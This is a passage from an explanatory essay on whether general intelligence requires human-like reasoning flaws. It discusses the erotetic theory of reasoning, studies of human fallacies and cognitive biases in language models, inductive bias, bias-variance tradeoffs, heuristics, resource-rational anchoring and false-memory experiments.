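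A well-chosen question can save much of this work. Suppose a broadcast is on network TV or the radio, or both. Suppose also that either it is not on the radio or it is on cable TV, or both. Most people cannot see what follows. But a reasoner can ask what happens if the broadcast is not on network TV. Then it must be on the radio, and so it must also be on cable. The broadcast is therefore on network TV, or on both radio and cable. The reasoner only had to consider a few possibilities at a time. The theorems do not settle the harder question of how much error limited computation forces on a reasoner.

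### Whether a machine would need the shortcut

The theory's formalism contains a simpler rule that avoids these fallacies. The reasoner adds each new fact to every alternative, without looking for matches, and then deletes any alternative that contradicts itself. Learning that the street is wet gives $\{RW, \neg RW\}$, which leaves open whether it rained. Learning that it rained gives $\{RW, \neg RR\}$. Deleting the contradictory $\neg RR$ leaves $RW$, so the reasoner correctly concludes that the street is wet.

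Koralus and Mascarenhas reject this as a description of people, because learning to reason logically ought to be extremely easy if we had such a simple rule. But their objection is about human psychology, so a programmer could still use the rule. The main loss would be speed, because modus ponens would need the same check for contradictions as modus tollens. If the theory is right, humans commit the fallacies because reasoning that way saves effort, and a careful reasoner could still reach all the valid conclusions.

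Programs that reason like this already exist. Richardson and colleagues used one to mark the answers in their study of language models. It checks whether the premises contradict the negation of a conclusion, in which case the conclusion follows. Such a program doesn't tend to conclude that Mary has an ace, but it isn't generally intelligent either, because someone has to translate each problem into logical notation first. It shows that the fallacy can be separated from deductive ability, but not from the ability to work out which possibilities matter when nobody has listed them.

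The shortcut might also help because some invalid inferences are useful. In an example from the book that Hoek describes, people accept "dogs are lazy" on thin evidence and then conclude that John's dog is lazy. The conclusion does not follow, but the book argues that such inferences are reasonable in the right context and, in Hoek's summary, that jumping to conclusions is "a normal component of healthy cognition".

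The inference about John's dog is a mistake in deductive logic, but it may be fine as reasoning under uncertainty if the reasoner concludes only that the dog is *probably* lazy and the evidence supports that. A system without reasoning flaws could make the same guess, as long as it didn't treat the guess as proved.

### Other explanations of the same errors

Koralus and Mascarenhas took much of their theory from *mental-model theory*, which Philip Johnson-Laird and colleagues developed. In that theory too, people represent premises as small models of possible situations, combine the models, and accept whatever holds in the result. The models include only what the premises make explicit, so people can overlook possibilities. Koralus and Mascarenhas add the idea that people combine models to answer questions, and they define each step precisely enough for a computer to calculate the theory's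 predictions.

They claim that earlier accounts do not capture their new fallacy about John and Mary, which, if true, would favour the erotetic theory. The choice between the two theories matters less for the claim about AGI, because in both, correct and incorrect conclusions come from the same kind of representation. The shared-mechanism version of that claim could therefore be true even if Koralus is wrong about the role of questions.

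The single-procedure account contrasts more sharply with accounts that attribute errors to separate *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for particular kinds of judgment. For example, people might commit the conjunction fallacy about Linda because they judge probability by resemblance, and her description resembles a feminist. If each error came from its own heuristic, someone might lose one heuristic and keep the rest of their reasoning intact. Interfering with a single procedure would be riskier if it produced all the errors as well as valid inferences such as modus ponens.

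The erotetic theory treats Linda's case as another version of Mary's ace. The two alternatives are "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller". The description of Linda as a student concerned about discrimination supports "feminist", which appears only in the second alternative, so people favour that one.

Hoek also describes how the theory accounts for the *decoy effect*. A magazine offers an online subscription for \$59, a print subscription for \$125, and both together for \$125. Hardly anyone wants print alone, but including it makes people more likely to choose the combined offer. According to the theory, the shopper starts with three alternatives: online is best, print is best, or the combination is best. The shopper then notices that the combination beats print. Only the third alternative requires this to be true, so the shopper drops the other two without comparing the combination with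 the online subscription.

Hoek finds some of these parallels convincing but notes that each example fits the pattern only under particular assumptions. In the decoy case, the shopper has to start by asking which offer is best and then make one comparison before the others. Hoek also objects that the theory's definitions become much more complicated as it covers more kinds of reasoning. This weakens the argument for a single source of error, because a theory that has to be extended for each kind of mistake starts to resemble the collection of separate heuristics it was meant to replace.

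### Whether language models learn the fallacies

If good and bad reasoning come from one procedure, a system that learns to imitate good human reasoning might pick up the fallacies too. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argue that this could happen even if most of the reasoning in its training text was correct. In March 2023 they gave 61 problems from Koralus's book to three OpenAI models. For each problem, they asked what, if anything, follows, and separately whether a particular conclusion follows. An answer counted as a human-like fallacy if it was wrong and the erotetic theory predicted it.

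| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a correct answer | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Produced a human-like fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Endorsed a correct answer | 48% | 52% | 72% |
| Endorsed a human-like fallacy | 18% | 23% | 20% |

The increase in fallacies from 18% to 34% was statistically significant, but it occurred only when the models produced their own conclusions. When they judged a conclusion the researchers supplied, the change was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers than GPT-3 in both conditions.

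Human-like fallacies seem to have partly replaced other mistakes. If no answer counted as both correct and fallacious, GPT-3 made other kinds of errors on about 26% of the problems, and GPT-4 on about 2%. So GPT-4 did better overall, but nearly all of its errors were ones that people also make.

This fits the idea that the models learned a human procedure, but they may simply have learned the fallacies from examples. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes cognitive biases in language models partly to errors in human writing and partly to training on the preferences of human raters, who are also biased. A better test of the shared procedure would be to train a model on text containing only valid inferences and see whether it still committed the fallacies.

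Koralus and Wang-Maścianica also tested the theory's remedy. On problems where the models had committed fallacies, they told the models to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives. With GPT-3.5, this instruction blocked 14 of 17 fallacies, while a simple instruction to reason step by step blocked 4. But with GPT-4, it blocked 7 of 19, and the simple instruction blocked 8. They retested only problems the models had gotten wrong, so the experiment does not show whether the instructions would have spoiled any correct answers.

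### The larger test of 2025

Richardson and colleagues, including Koralus, tested 38 language models on many more problems. They wrote a program that generates logic puzzles on which the erotetic theory predicts a fallacy, and they put the puzzles into unusual settings, such as an alchemist's notes on mysterious substances. This made it unlikely that the models had seen the puzzles in training. Removing faulty items left 383 puzzles. They measured each model's general strength by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models.

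For each model, they calculated the share of its wrong answers that were human-like fallacies:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{human-like fallacies}}{\text{all wrong answers}}.$$

This share tended to be higher in stronger models, with a rank correlation of $\rho = 0.36$, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. If there were no real association, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 3% of the time ($p = 0.0265$). The share also rose with estimated training compute in the 19 models that had estimates.

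The study found that human fallacies make up a larger share of stronger models' errors, but it did not find that stronger models commit more of them. For example, a weak model might get 250 puzzles wrong, 50 of them in the human way, while a strong model gets 100 wrong, 40 of them in the human way. The strong model's share would be twice as high, at 40% rather than 20%, but it would commit fewer fallacies.

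In the actual data, neither accuracy nor the absolute rate of human-like fallacies was significantly related to model strength. If accuracy is unrelated to strength, a rising share of fallacies among the errors should mean slightly more fallacies on average, but accuracy varied so widely between models that a small trend would be hard to detect. Richardson and colleagues describe their result as "inverse scaling", in which better models become more susceptible to certain fallacies. That goes beyond the evidence, which concerns the make-up of the errors rather than their number.

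The differences between individual models are more informative about separability. Average accuracy was 40.6%, but one model was right 91.7% of the time. Since all the puzzles invite a fallacy, that model can have committed the predicted one on no more than 8.3% of them. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, seems to have committed only about two human-like fallacies in the whole test. (Reversing the premises blocked half of its fallacies, and the reported test statistic of 0.58 is what a drop from two to one would give.)

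However, high scores on this test may partly reflect caution. Any answer that followed from the premises counted as correct, so a model could be right just by repeating a premise. The puzzles also leave out problems on which the human shortcut works, so the test cannot show whether models that avoided the fallacies had lost anything useful.

Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises, which doesn't change what follows logically. According to the erotetic theory, this should reduce fallacies, because a reasoner who hears about Sally's king first has no question yet for it to answer. Reversal blocked between 20% and 88% of fallacies, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant in 27 of the 38 models. Some of those fallacies might have disappeared if the researchers had just repeated the original question, since a model's answers can vary between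 runs. Still, the result suggests that many models could reach the right answer from the same premises, and that the order of the premises often determined whether they did.

### Other biases in models that reason at length

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether writing out more reasoning before answering reduces six human biases in language models, including anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number) and framing (being swayed by equivalent wordings). It covered seven models from four families, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all older than GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

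Each of the 30 test items described a management decision in two versions that differed only in some irrelevant feature, such as a starting number. The model chose an option on a numbered scale. Kraishan measured bias as

$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the model's average choices in the neutral and the biased version, $n$ is the number of options, and $k$ is $1$ or $-1$, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. For example, if a high starting number moves the average choice from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2.

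The models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than similar models that did not. Their shifts were 0.031 larger on average, ignoring direction, but this difference could be due to chance. Having the same model reason more did not reliably reduce bias either.

This is a fairly weak test of extended deliberation, because the models often reasoned only briefly. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), but GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 on average whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620.

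Only anchoring clearly went in the human direction. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project because of past investment) tended to go the opposite way in all seven models. Each bias was tested with five items, and only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. A model that overcorrects for a human bias still has a flaw, since an irrelevant feature changes its answer. But the flaw is different from ours, which is evidence against the idea that broadly capable systems must share our particular biases.

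Earlier studies that Kraishan reviews also found that biases could change separately. Hagendorff and colleagues reported that intuitive biases in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Knipper and colleagues found that two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models but did no better on other biases. If a single procedure produced all these biases in language models, it would be surprising for one bias to weaken so much without the others.

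Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the problem before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five anchoring items, although the effect narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.057$). The instruction is easy to add, and like the erotetic theory's remedy, it prescribes a particular step rather than more thinking in general. It is uncertain whether it would work outside these items. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* reports that biases reduced in one context often return in another.

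## Biases that come from limited data and limited computation

The shortcut that leads people to conclude that Mary has an ace saves effort, and every reasoner with limited data and a finite computer has to save effort. This suggests a broader argument that no general intelligence can be free of errors caused by bias, because every finite mind needs biases and biases cause errors. The argument draws on machine learning, statistics and the psychology of judgment, and "bias" means something different in each.

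### Why a learner needs assumptions

Suppose a machine has a lamp and three switches, which makes eight possible settings. A learner has tried five of them. The lamp was on in all four settings with the first switch up, and off when all three switches were down. Most people would predict that the lamp stays off in the three untried settings, because the first switch seems to control it.

The observations alone don't favour that prediction. The lamp could be on or off in each of the three untried settings, so $2^3 = 8$ different wirings fit everything the learner has seen. In any one untried setting, the lamp is on under four of these wirings and off under the other four. A learner whose only criterion was fit with the observations could remember the five results but would have no basis for predicting a sixth.

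To predict anything, the learner needs a *bias*, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). This is the inductive bias described in the first section. For example, a preference for wirings in which one switch does everything picks out one of the eight.

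The preference may be wrong, for example if the lamp also lights when the other two switches are both up. A learner that can only represent single-switch rules will never learn this, however many settings it tries. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) described this problem in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* and proposed a learner that extends the language in which it expresses its concepts. Gordon and desJardins likewise treat selecting and evaluating biases as a critical task for an intelligent system. A learner can therefore replace an inductive bias that works badly, but it always needs some assumptions, because it must have a basis for choosing the replacement.

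### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

The *no-free-lunch theorems* extend this point to all learners. Every learner has the same average accuracy on cases it has not seen, if the average is taken over every possible truth with equal weight.

In the lamp example, each prediction about an untried setting is right under four of the eight wirings. Someone who predicts "off" for all three untried settings therefore gets 1.5 right on average. Tossing a coin gives the same average, as does predicting "on" all three times because the pattern suggests "off".

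This result depends on the equal weights. If all eight wirings were equally likely, nobody could learn anything about the other settings from the five observations. But if people tend to build simple machines, the single-switch wiring might be nine times as likely as each of the other seven. The person who predicts "off" would then average 2.25 out of 3, and the contrarian would average 0.75.

The theorems therefore rule out a learner that outperforms the others when all conceivable worlds count equally. None of the definitions in the second section requires AGI to do that, and humans couldn't do it either. Most of the definitions require human-level performance on human tasks, and Legg and Hutter's measure gives simpler environments more weight.

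A blog post, 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, uses the same name for the looser claim that every heuristic is good for some things and bad for others. It concludes that general intelligence may make little sense as a scientific goal, but that a machine could still do enough tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone. Such a machine would need assumptions that suit those tasks, but the theorems give no reason to think these must be the assumptions humans make.

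### Bias and variance

In statistics, bias is a kind of average error. Imagine that a learner receives many different samples of the same size and makes a prediction from each. Its *bias* is the gap between its average prediction and the truth. Its *variance* measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. If $f(x)$ is the true value, $\hat f(x)$ the prediction, and $y$ an observation that differs from $f(x)$ by random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

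$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}.$$

For example, one estate agent might price houses by floor area alone, and another by floor area and twenty other features. The first agent's rule will always be somewhat wrong, because other features matter too. The second agent's rule could be right on average, but if the agent has few past sales to learn from, the rule will reflect coincidences, such as two expensive houses that both had green doors.

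Suppose that with 10 past sales the simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, while the flexible rule has a squared bias of 0 and a variance of 9. Suppose also that variance falls in proportion as the number of sales grows. Ignoring noise, the expected errors are:

| Past sales | Simple rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 20 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 |
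| 100 | 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

With 10 sales, the biased rule is the better choice. An agent who uses it for that reason has no reasoning flaw, even though its estimates are predictably off. With 100 sales, the flexible rule is much better, and an agent who still prices by floor area alone is ignoring useful evidence.

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) fitted curves of varying flexibility to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves matched the sample more closely, but a fairly simple one, a degree-4 polynomial, predicted new observations best. In a second example, they chose a degree-3 polynomial as the true curve. A degree-2 polynomial predicted better than a degree-10 one, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can match the true curve's shape.

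### Heuristics that predict better than fuller models

Gigerenzer and Brighton use this mathematics to defend human heuristics. One of them, *take-the-best*, is a way to judge which of two things is greater, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. Each cue has a *validity*, the share of correct answers among the comparisons in which it favours one side:

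$$v = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}.$$

The reasoner checks the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that differs between the cities, and ignores the rest. A second heuristic, *tallying*, counts the cues in favour of each city and gives each cue the same weight. Suppose having a football team is the most valid cue, and one city has a team while the other has a university and a trade-fair site. The reasoner would choose the first city using take-the-best and the second using tallying.

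These heuristics are usually compared with multiple linear regression, which estimates the best weight for every cue and accounts for overlap between cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Regression fitted the known cases better, but both heuristics predicted new ones better. Take-the-best was the most accurate of the three even though it looked up only 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for the others. When the researchers asked audiences to predict the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

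In a test on city populations, take-the-best also did better than several machine-learning methods, including two that build decision trees. It even did better than a more careful version of itself, which reorders the cues to allow for their overlap, because estimates of that overlap are unreliable with little data. But the careful version did better in one of two artificial environments that Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed, and in both environments the difference between the two versions came almost entirely from variance.

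They then argue that any method flexible enough for every kind of problem will have high variance, so controlling variance means giving up the ideal of general-purpose inference, at least to some degree. They think a mind can do better with a toolbox of biased and specialised heuristics. If so, the breadth of human intelligence may depend on biased heuristics.

This reasoning is strongest when data are scarce. Gigerenzer and Brighton expected a single general-purpose tool with many adjustable parameters to be unstable, but today's large language models are such tools and handle a very wide range of tasks. They learn from far more text than any person could read, and their design and training give them inductive biases of their own. Their success counts against the idea that a toolbox like Gigerenzer and Brighton's is the only way to handle so many tasks, though the two may still be right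 about a person choosing between two cities with little evidence.

### Whether ignoring information is what helps

In 2018 a reply to the case for heuristics came from Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. A *prior* is what a Bayesian reasoner believes before seeing the data, and a stronger prior takes more data to overturn. Parpart and colleagues start from *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

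$$\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \theta\,\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the past outcomes $y$, given the cues $X$. The second penalizes large weights. When $\theta = 0$ there is no penalty, and the method is ordinary regression. A larger $\theta$ is equivalent to a stronger prior belief that the weights are close to zero.

Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the learner already knows which way each cue points, for example that a higher league position never makes a team less likely to win. They prove that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights shrink towards zero and become equal. Weights of 0.9 and 0.3 might become 0.0101 and 0.0100. Only the weights' relative sizes affect which of two options the learner chooses, so it ends up counting cues, which is tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses information about the overlap between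 cues, becomes take-the-best in the same way.

This puts each heuristic at one end of a scale, with ordinary regression at the other. Parpart and colleagues tested the points in between on the same 20 data sets, and an intermediate prior did best on every one. They conclude that the heuristics work because they rest on strong assumptions that happen to be roughly right, not because they ignore information, and that a learner can do better by applying those assumptions less strictly and using all the data.

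Their results also explain some of the original advantage. Ordinary regression beat tallying when the learner knew the direction of every cue in advance, so regression did worse in the earlier comparisons partly because it got some directions wrong. For example, a few odd sales could make an extra bedroom appear to lower the price. The amount of data matters too. On a set of 22 houses, take-the-best predicted prices better than regression after training on 20 pairs, but regression was better after 100 pairs.

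Gigerenzer and Brighton claimed that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies in such cases, even if thinking took no effort. That may be true if ordinary regression is the only alternative, but it isn't true of the better methods that Parpart and colleagues found. However, the best strength for the prior depends on the environment, and a learner has to find a good one without seeing the answers. It could try several strengths on part of its data, but that takes more data and more computation. Parpart and colleagues also say that more information is always better only where "restrictions on algorithms are set aside", which a real mind can't do.

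They leave open whether the brain can carry out the intermediate methods or approximates them with heuristics that take less computation. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) suggests that the two ideas are compatible. Participants watched when the components of a system became active and inferred which ones caused which. A model that reduced the timings to simple counts and drew approximately Bayesian conclusions from them matched people's judgments at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristic accounts. If people work this way, they may be discarding detail because processing it takes a lot of computation.

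### What a finite computer cannot check

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made limited computation central to the study of decisions in the 1950s. His theory of *bounded rationality* holds that good decision strategies have to fit both the environment and the limits of the mind using them. One such strategy is *satisficing*, in which a person decides what would be good enough and takes the first option that qualifies instead of looking for the best one. For example, a house-hunter might stop at the first dry house within budget. Gigerenzer and Brighton give chess as an example of a problem where an optimal line of play exists but no computer or person can find it.

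Even avoiding contradictions can be too expensive. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculated what it would take to check a set of beliefs with a truth table, which has one line for every combination of true and false. With $n$ independent statements it has $2^n$ lines. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks a line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$ lines per second. Running for 20 billion years, Cherniak's figure for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than $2 \times 10^{41}$ lines. A table for 138 statements has

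$$2^{138} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{41}$$

lines, so the computer would not finish. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more statements, because each one doubles the table.

Comparing 138 beliefs two at a time would be easy, since they form only 9,453 pairs, but it would miss contradictions that involve three or more beliefs. For example, "Ann or Bob took the key", "Ann didn't take it" and "Bob didn't take it" can't all be true, although any two of them can.

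Cherniak's figures apply to truth tables, which are an especially slow method. Suppose someone has 137 beliefs of the form "if A then B", linking 138 statements in a chain. A program can follow the chain in 137 steps without building the table. Checking a set of statements for consistency is a well-studied problem called SAT, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. Computer scientists long assumed that the hardest cases of a standard form of SAT take exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved this assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). Whether any method is fast in every case is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in November 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*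 (2026).

A method can be faster than exponential and still be too slow. A method that takes $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps would need only about 3,400 steps for 138 statements. But Cherniak estimates that an adult mind holds about 2.3 million concepts, facts, memories and goals, and for that many statements the method would need more than $2^{1500}$ steps. Cherniak concludes that any program for the whole human mind would have to be "quick-and-dirty", meaning fast enough to run but not logically correct or complete.

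Some philosophers respond by changing the norm. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports, they take the impossibility of a complete check as a reason to think that complete consistency is the wrong standard for beliefs. On that view, someone whose beliefs contain a contradiction they could never have found has a limit and not a flaw. If complete consistency remains the standard, an AGI with millions of beliefs will probably fall short of it, just as people do. (Some limits would remain even with unlimited computation, but they are a matter for mathematical logic.)

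### Anchoring as a price worth paying

If perfect reasoning is unaffordable, a sensible standard is the best reasoning a given mind can afford. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, express this as a formula. For a brain $B$ in a given environment, the best heuristic is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)\big]\Big).$$

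$H_B$ is the set of heuristics the brain can carry out, and $u$ is the value of the resulting judgment or decision. The cost term depends on how long the heuristic takes ($t_h$), the mental resources it occupies ($\rho$), and how valuable those resources would be for something else ($\lambda$). Both averages also depend on the situation and on what the person already believes. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have mostly found the good heuristics. They don't suppose that people solve this equation in their heads.

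*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* applies this kind of analysis to anchoring, an apparent mistake in which an irrelevant number sways an estimate. In the resulting model, people start from the anchor and adjust towards a better answer. The model accounts for ten findings about anchoring. One is that the motive to be accurate affects the bias differently when people come up with the anchor themselves than when the experimenter supplies it.

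A simplified calculation shows why stopping early can make sense. Suppose a person's knowledge of geography would lead them, after unlimited thought, to put the length of the Danube at 2,800 kilometres. Someone has just asked whether it is longer than 1,200 kilometres, so they start there. Each adjustment halves the remaining gap, which is 1,600 kilometres at first, and the effort of making one is as bad, to them, as an error of 75 kilometres. After $n$ adjustments, the total cost is

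$$\frac{1600}{2^n} + 75n.$$

The penalty is 425 after three adjustments, 400 after four and 425 after five, so the person should stop after four and answer 2,700. If they had started from 4,400, they would have stopped at 2,900. The irrelevant question changes the answer by 200 kilometres, even though the person stops at the best point in both cases.

If each adjustment took a tenth of the computation, the best number of adjustments would be seven, and the two answers would differ by only 25 kilometres. More computation therefore reduces the bias but does not quite eliminate it.

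But the calculation assumes a fixed starting point. With little extra computation, a reasoner could start from the length of another big European river instead, and the irrelevant question would then have no effect. The reasoner could also notice that its adjustments halved each time, from 800 kilometres to 400, 200 and 100, work out that another 100 would remain, and add it. Real adjustments are less regular, but any reasoner that knows the size and direction of its average error can subtract it. Limited computation makes some inaccuracy unavoidable, but a *predictable* inaccuracy persists only if the reasoner can't recognise it or lacks the computation to correct it.

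$H_B$ matters so much in the formula because stopping short is optimal among the heuristics that a particular brain can carry out, and a different brain or computer has a different set. Kraishan found that restating every number seemed to reduce anchoring in language models (see the previous section), which hints that some of their anchoring can be removed with little extra computation.

Lieder (2020) argues more broadly that neither anchoring nor the *availability bias* (judging events as more common when they come to mind easily) proves that people are irrational. That may be right, but a resource-rational model's good fit to the data supports this conclusion less than it seems to. When such a model fails to match people's behaviour, researchers may revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes. With enough freedom to do that, they could make almost any bias look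 like an efficient use of limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They also cite evidence of an unexpected departure from resource rationality, in which people gather more information than is worth their time in simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of a set of dots are moving.

### Whether biases are "engines of cognition"

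*Biases are engines of cognition* (2022), a short post by the AI company Conjecture, makes the boldest version of the argument. It argues that what we call cognitive biases are really "engines of cognition, each exploiting regularities of the universe", and that it was easier for evolution to accumulate these than to produce reasoning from first principles. For example, people in social settings rely on intuition rather than calculating who knows what. On this account, human general intelligence emerged when enough of these biases were combined.

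Critics objected that the post describes heuristics rather than cognitive biases. A heuristic is a procedure, and a cognitive bias is the departure from a norm that sometimes results from it. Judging a stranger's honesty by their manner may well be useful, but its usefulness doesn't come from the resulting tendency to trust confident liars.

The objection is partly about words, but the argument for flawed AGI depends on using "bias" in two senses. In the first sense, a bias is an assumption that goes beyond the data, and no learner can generalise without one. In the second, a bias is a systematic departure from logic or probability theory, and people have biases of this kind. The argument has to switch from the first sense to the second to conclude that a general learner needs the human kind. The person who guesses that the first switch controls the lamp has an inductive bias, and the estate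 agent with ten past sales has a statistical bias, but neither has a reasoning flaw.

Conjecture claims that combining enough biases "was enough to create a general intelligence". Even if that is right about the history, it only makes biases sufficient, and the claim about AGI needs them to be necessary. Similarly, people first flew in hot-air balloons, but there are other ways to fly.

Another response to the post comes closer to supporting a real link between flaws and abilities. On this view, a mind can reason fairly well even if each of its parts reasons badly, because the parts' errors partly cancel. One part proposes ideas without checking whether they are possible, and another criticises those ideas without checking whether the criticism is fair.

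Removing one flaw from such a mind could make it worse. Suppose a builder always underestimates how long a job will take by 20%, but adds 25% to every estimate before quoting it, out of an exaggerated fear of disappointing customers. The quotes are accurate because $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$. If the builder loses only the fear, every job will run late. The test from the first section would make the fear seem inseparable from the builder's reliability, but only because the experimenter removed one flaw at a time. A builder who lost both flaws would still give accurate quotes.

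### Which shortcuts a general system would need

Limited resources are a bigger problem for a system that also has to be broad. It needs either many shortcuts or a few that it uses widely. Lieder and Griffiths point out that having a separate heuristic for every situation would be prohibitively expensive, partly because of the difficulty of choosing between them. A general system will therefore sometimes use a shortcut where it works badly, and because the shortcut is a fixed procedure, it will tend to go wrong in the same way each time. By the strict norms of logic and probability theory, that is a reasoning flaw, and it is hard to see how any finite system could avoid every flaw of this sort. (Tasks that share memories or concepts can also interfere with one another, which is a separate source of error.)

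The system can limit the harm from its errors by giving each answer a suitable probability. If a shortcut is right in 75% of comparisons, a system that uses it and reports 75% confidence will be wrong a quarter of the time without being overconfident overall. It may still be overconfident about some group of cases. Once it can identify that group, it can adjust the probabilities or use a different method there.

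Which flaws remain depends on the system's data and hardware. A person multiplying 4,817 × 962 in their head may sensibly round it to 5,000 × 1,000 and answer five million, which is about 8% too high. A computer doesn't need this shortcut because it can do the exact multiplication almost instantly. In chess, more computing power lets a program look further ahead, but the number of possible continuations grows so quickly that the program still has to judge most positions by approximation. A much faster computer would also have to approximate, though it would misjudge different positions than a human player does.

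## Errors that come from reusing memories and concepts

A mind with limited resources can also save effort by storing the parts of its experience once and reusing them. Suppose someone has had lunch with Ana at the harbour and with Ben at the museum. If their memory stores people and places separately, they can picture Ana at the museum and guess whether she would enjoy it. But a year later, the same ability to recombine memories may leave them sure that they took her there. Reusing concepts can cause similar errors. Someone who has learned to judge whether tomatoes are ripe by their colour can do the same with strawberries, but may throw out ripe figs because they are green.

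If the same recombination process produces both the useful results and the mistakes, this is an example of the shared-mechanism version of the claim about AGI. People should then make more of these mistakes when they recombine memories successfully, and fewer when they lose the ability to recombine them.

### False memories of words

James Deese devised the standard way of inducing false memories in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995. Participants hear a list of fifteen words closely associated with *sleep*, such as *bed*, *rest*, *awake*, *tired* and *dream*, but not *sleep* itself. Psychologists call the missing word a *critical lure* because many participants later say they heard it.

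*The Neuropsychology of Memory Illusions* (Schacter, Verfaellie and Pradere, 1996) summarises the 1995 results. In one experiment, participants who had first tried to recall the lists recognised 79% of the words they had heard and falsely recognised 81% of the lures. Without the recall attempt, the figures were 65% and 72%. Participants were as confident about the lures as about the words they had heard.

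Harvard psychologist Daniel Schacter regards such errors as by-products of a useful system. In a 2017 address that the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Exploring the Minutiae of Memory*, he suggested that memory is constructive because this preserves the general meaning of experiences, and people rarely need every detail. He and Donna Addis had earlier proposed that people imagine future events by recombining parts of past ones, and that this leaves them prone to combining parts wrongly.

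The word lists are only weak evidence for that proposal, because they show that people make the error but not that the participants were using the same process for anything useful at the time.

### False memories after correct inferences

In *Flexible Retrieval*, Carpenter and Schacter (2017) designed a task that could show both. Participants studied pairs of everyday scenes. One scene might show a man with a toy truck in a room with a white couch, and the other a woman with the same truck in a room with a brown couch. Participants tried to learn which object went with each person and that the truck linked the man to the woman.

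Participants came back one or two days later for two kinds of test. In the inference test, they saw the man and chose which of two other people he was linked to. In the detail test, they were asked, for example, what colour the couch was in the man's scene (white, brown or grey), and then where they remembered seeing it. Someone who chose brown and placed it in the man's scene had moved a detail from one memory to the other.

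The detail questions came before the inference test for half of the pairs and after it for the other half. This timing separates two explanations. If people mix up the couches because they linked the scenes while studying them, correct inferences should be associated with more false memories both before and after the test. If people mix up the couches when they combine the scenes to answer the inference question, the extra errors should appear only after the test.

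Carpenter and Schacter ran four versions, each with usable data from 24 people. The table gives the share of detail questions that produced a false memory.

| Experiment | Correct inference, asked before | Correct inference, asked after | Failed inference, asked before | Failed inference, asked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| 2 | 22% | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| 3 | 22% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
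| 4 | 19% | 26% | 23% | 23% |

The extra errors appeared only after correct inferences. They persisted when half an hour of unrelated tasks separated the tests (experiment 3), and when participants had answered no questions about the original person-object pairs in between (experiment 4). Participants did not become significantly more likely to choose grey, a colour in neither scene, so their memory was not just getting worse in general.

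This is good evidence that making an inference causes some false memories. But the error rate rose only from about 21% to 27% on average, so nearly four-fifths of the errors would probably have happened without any inference.

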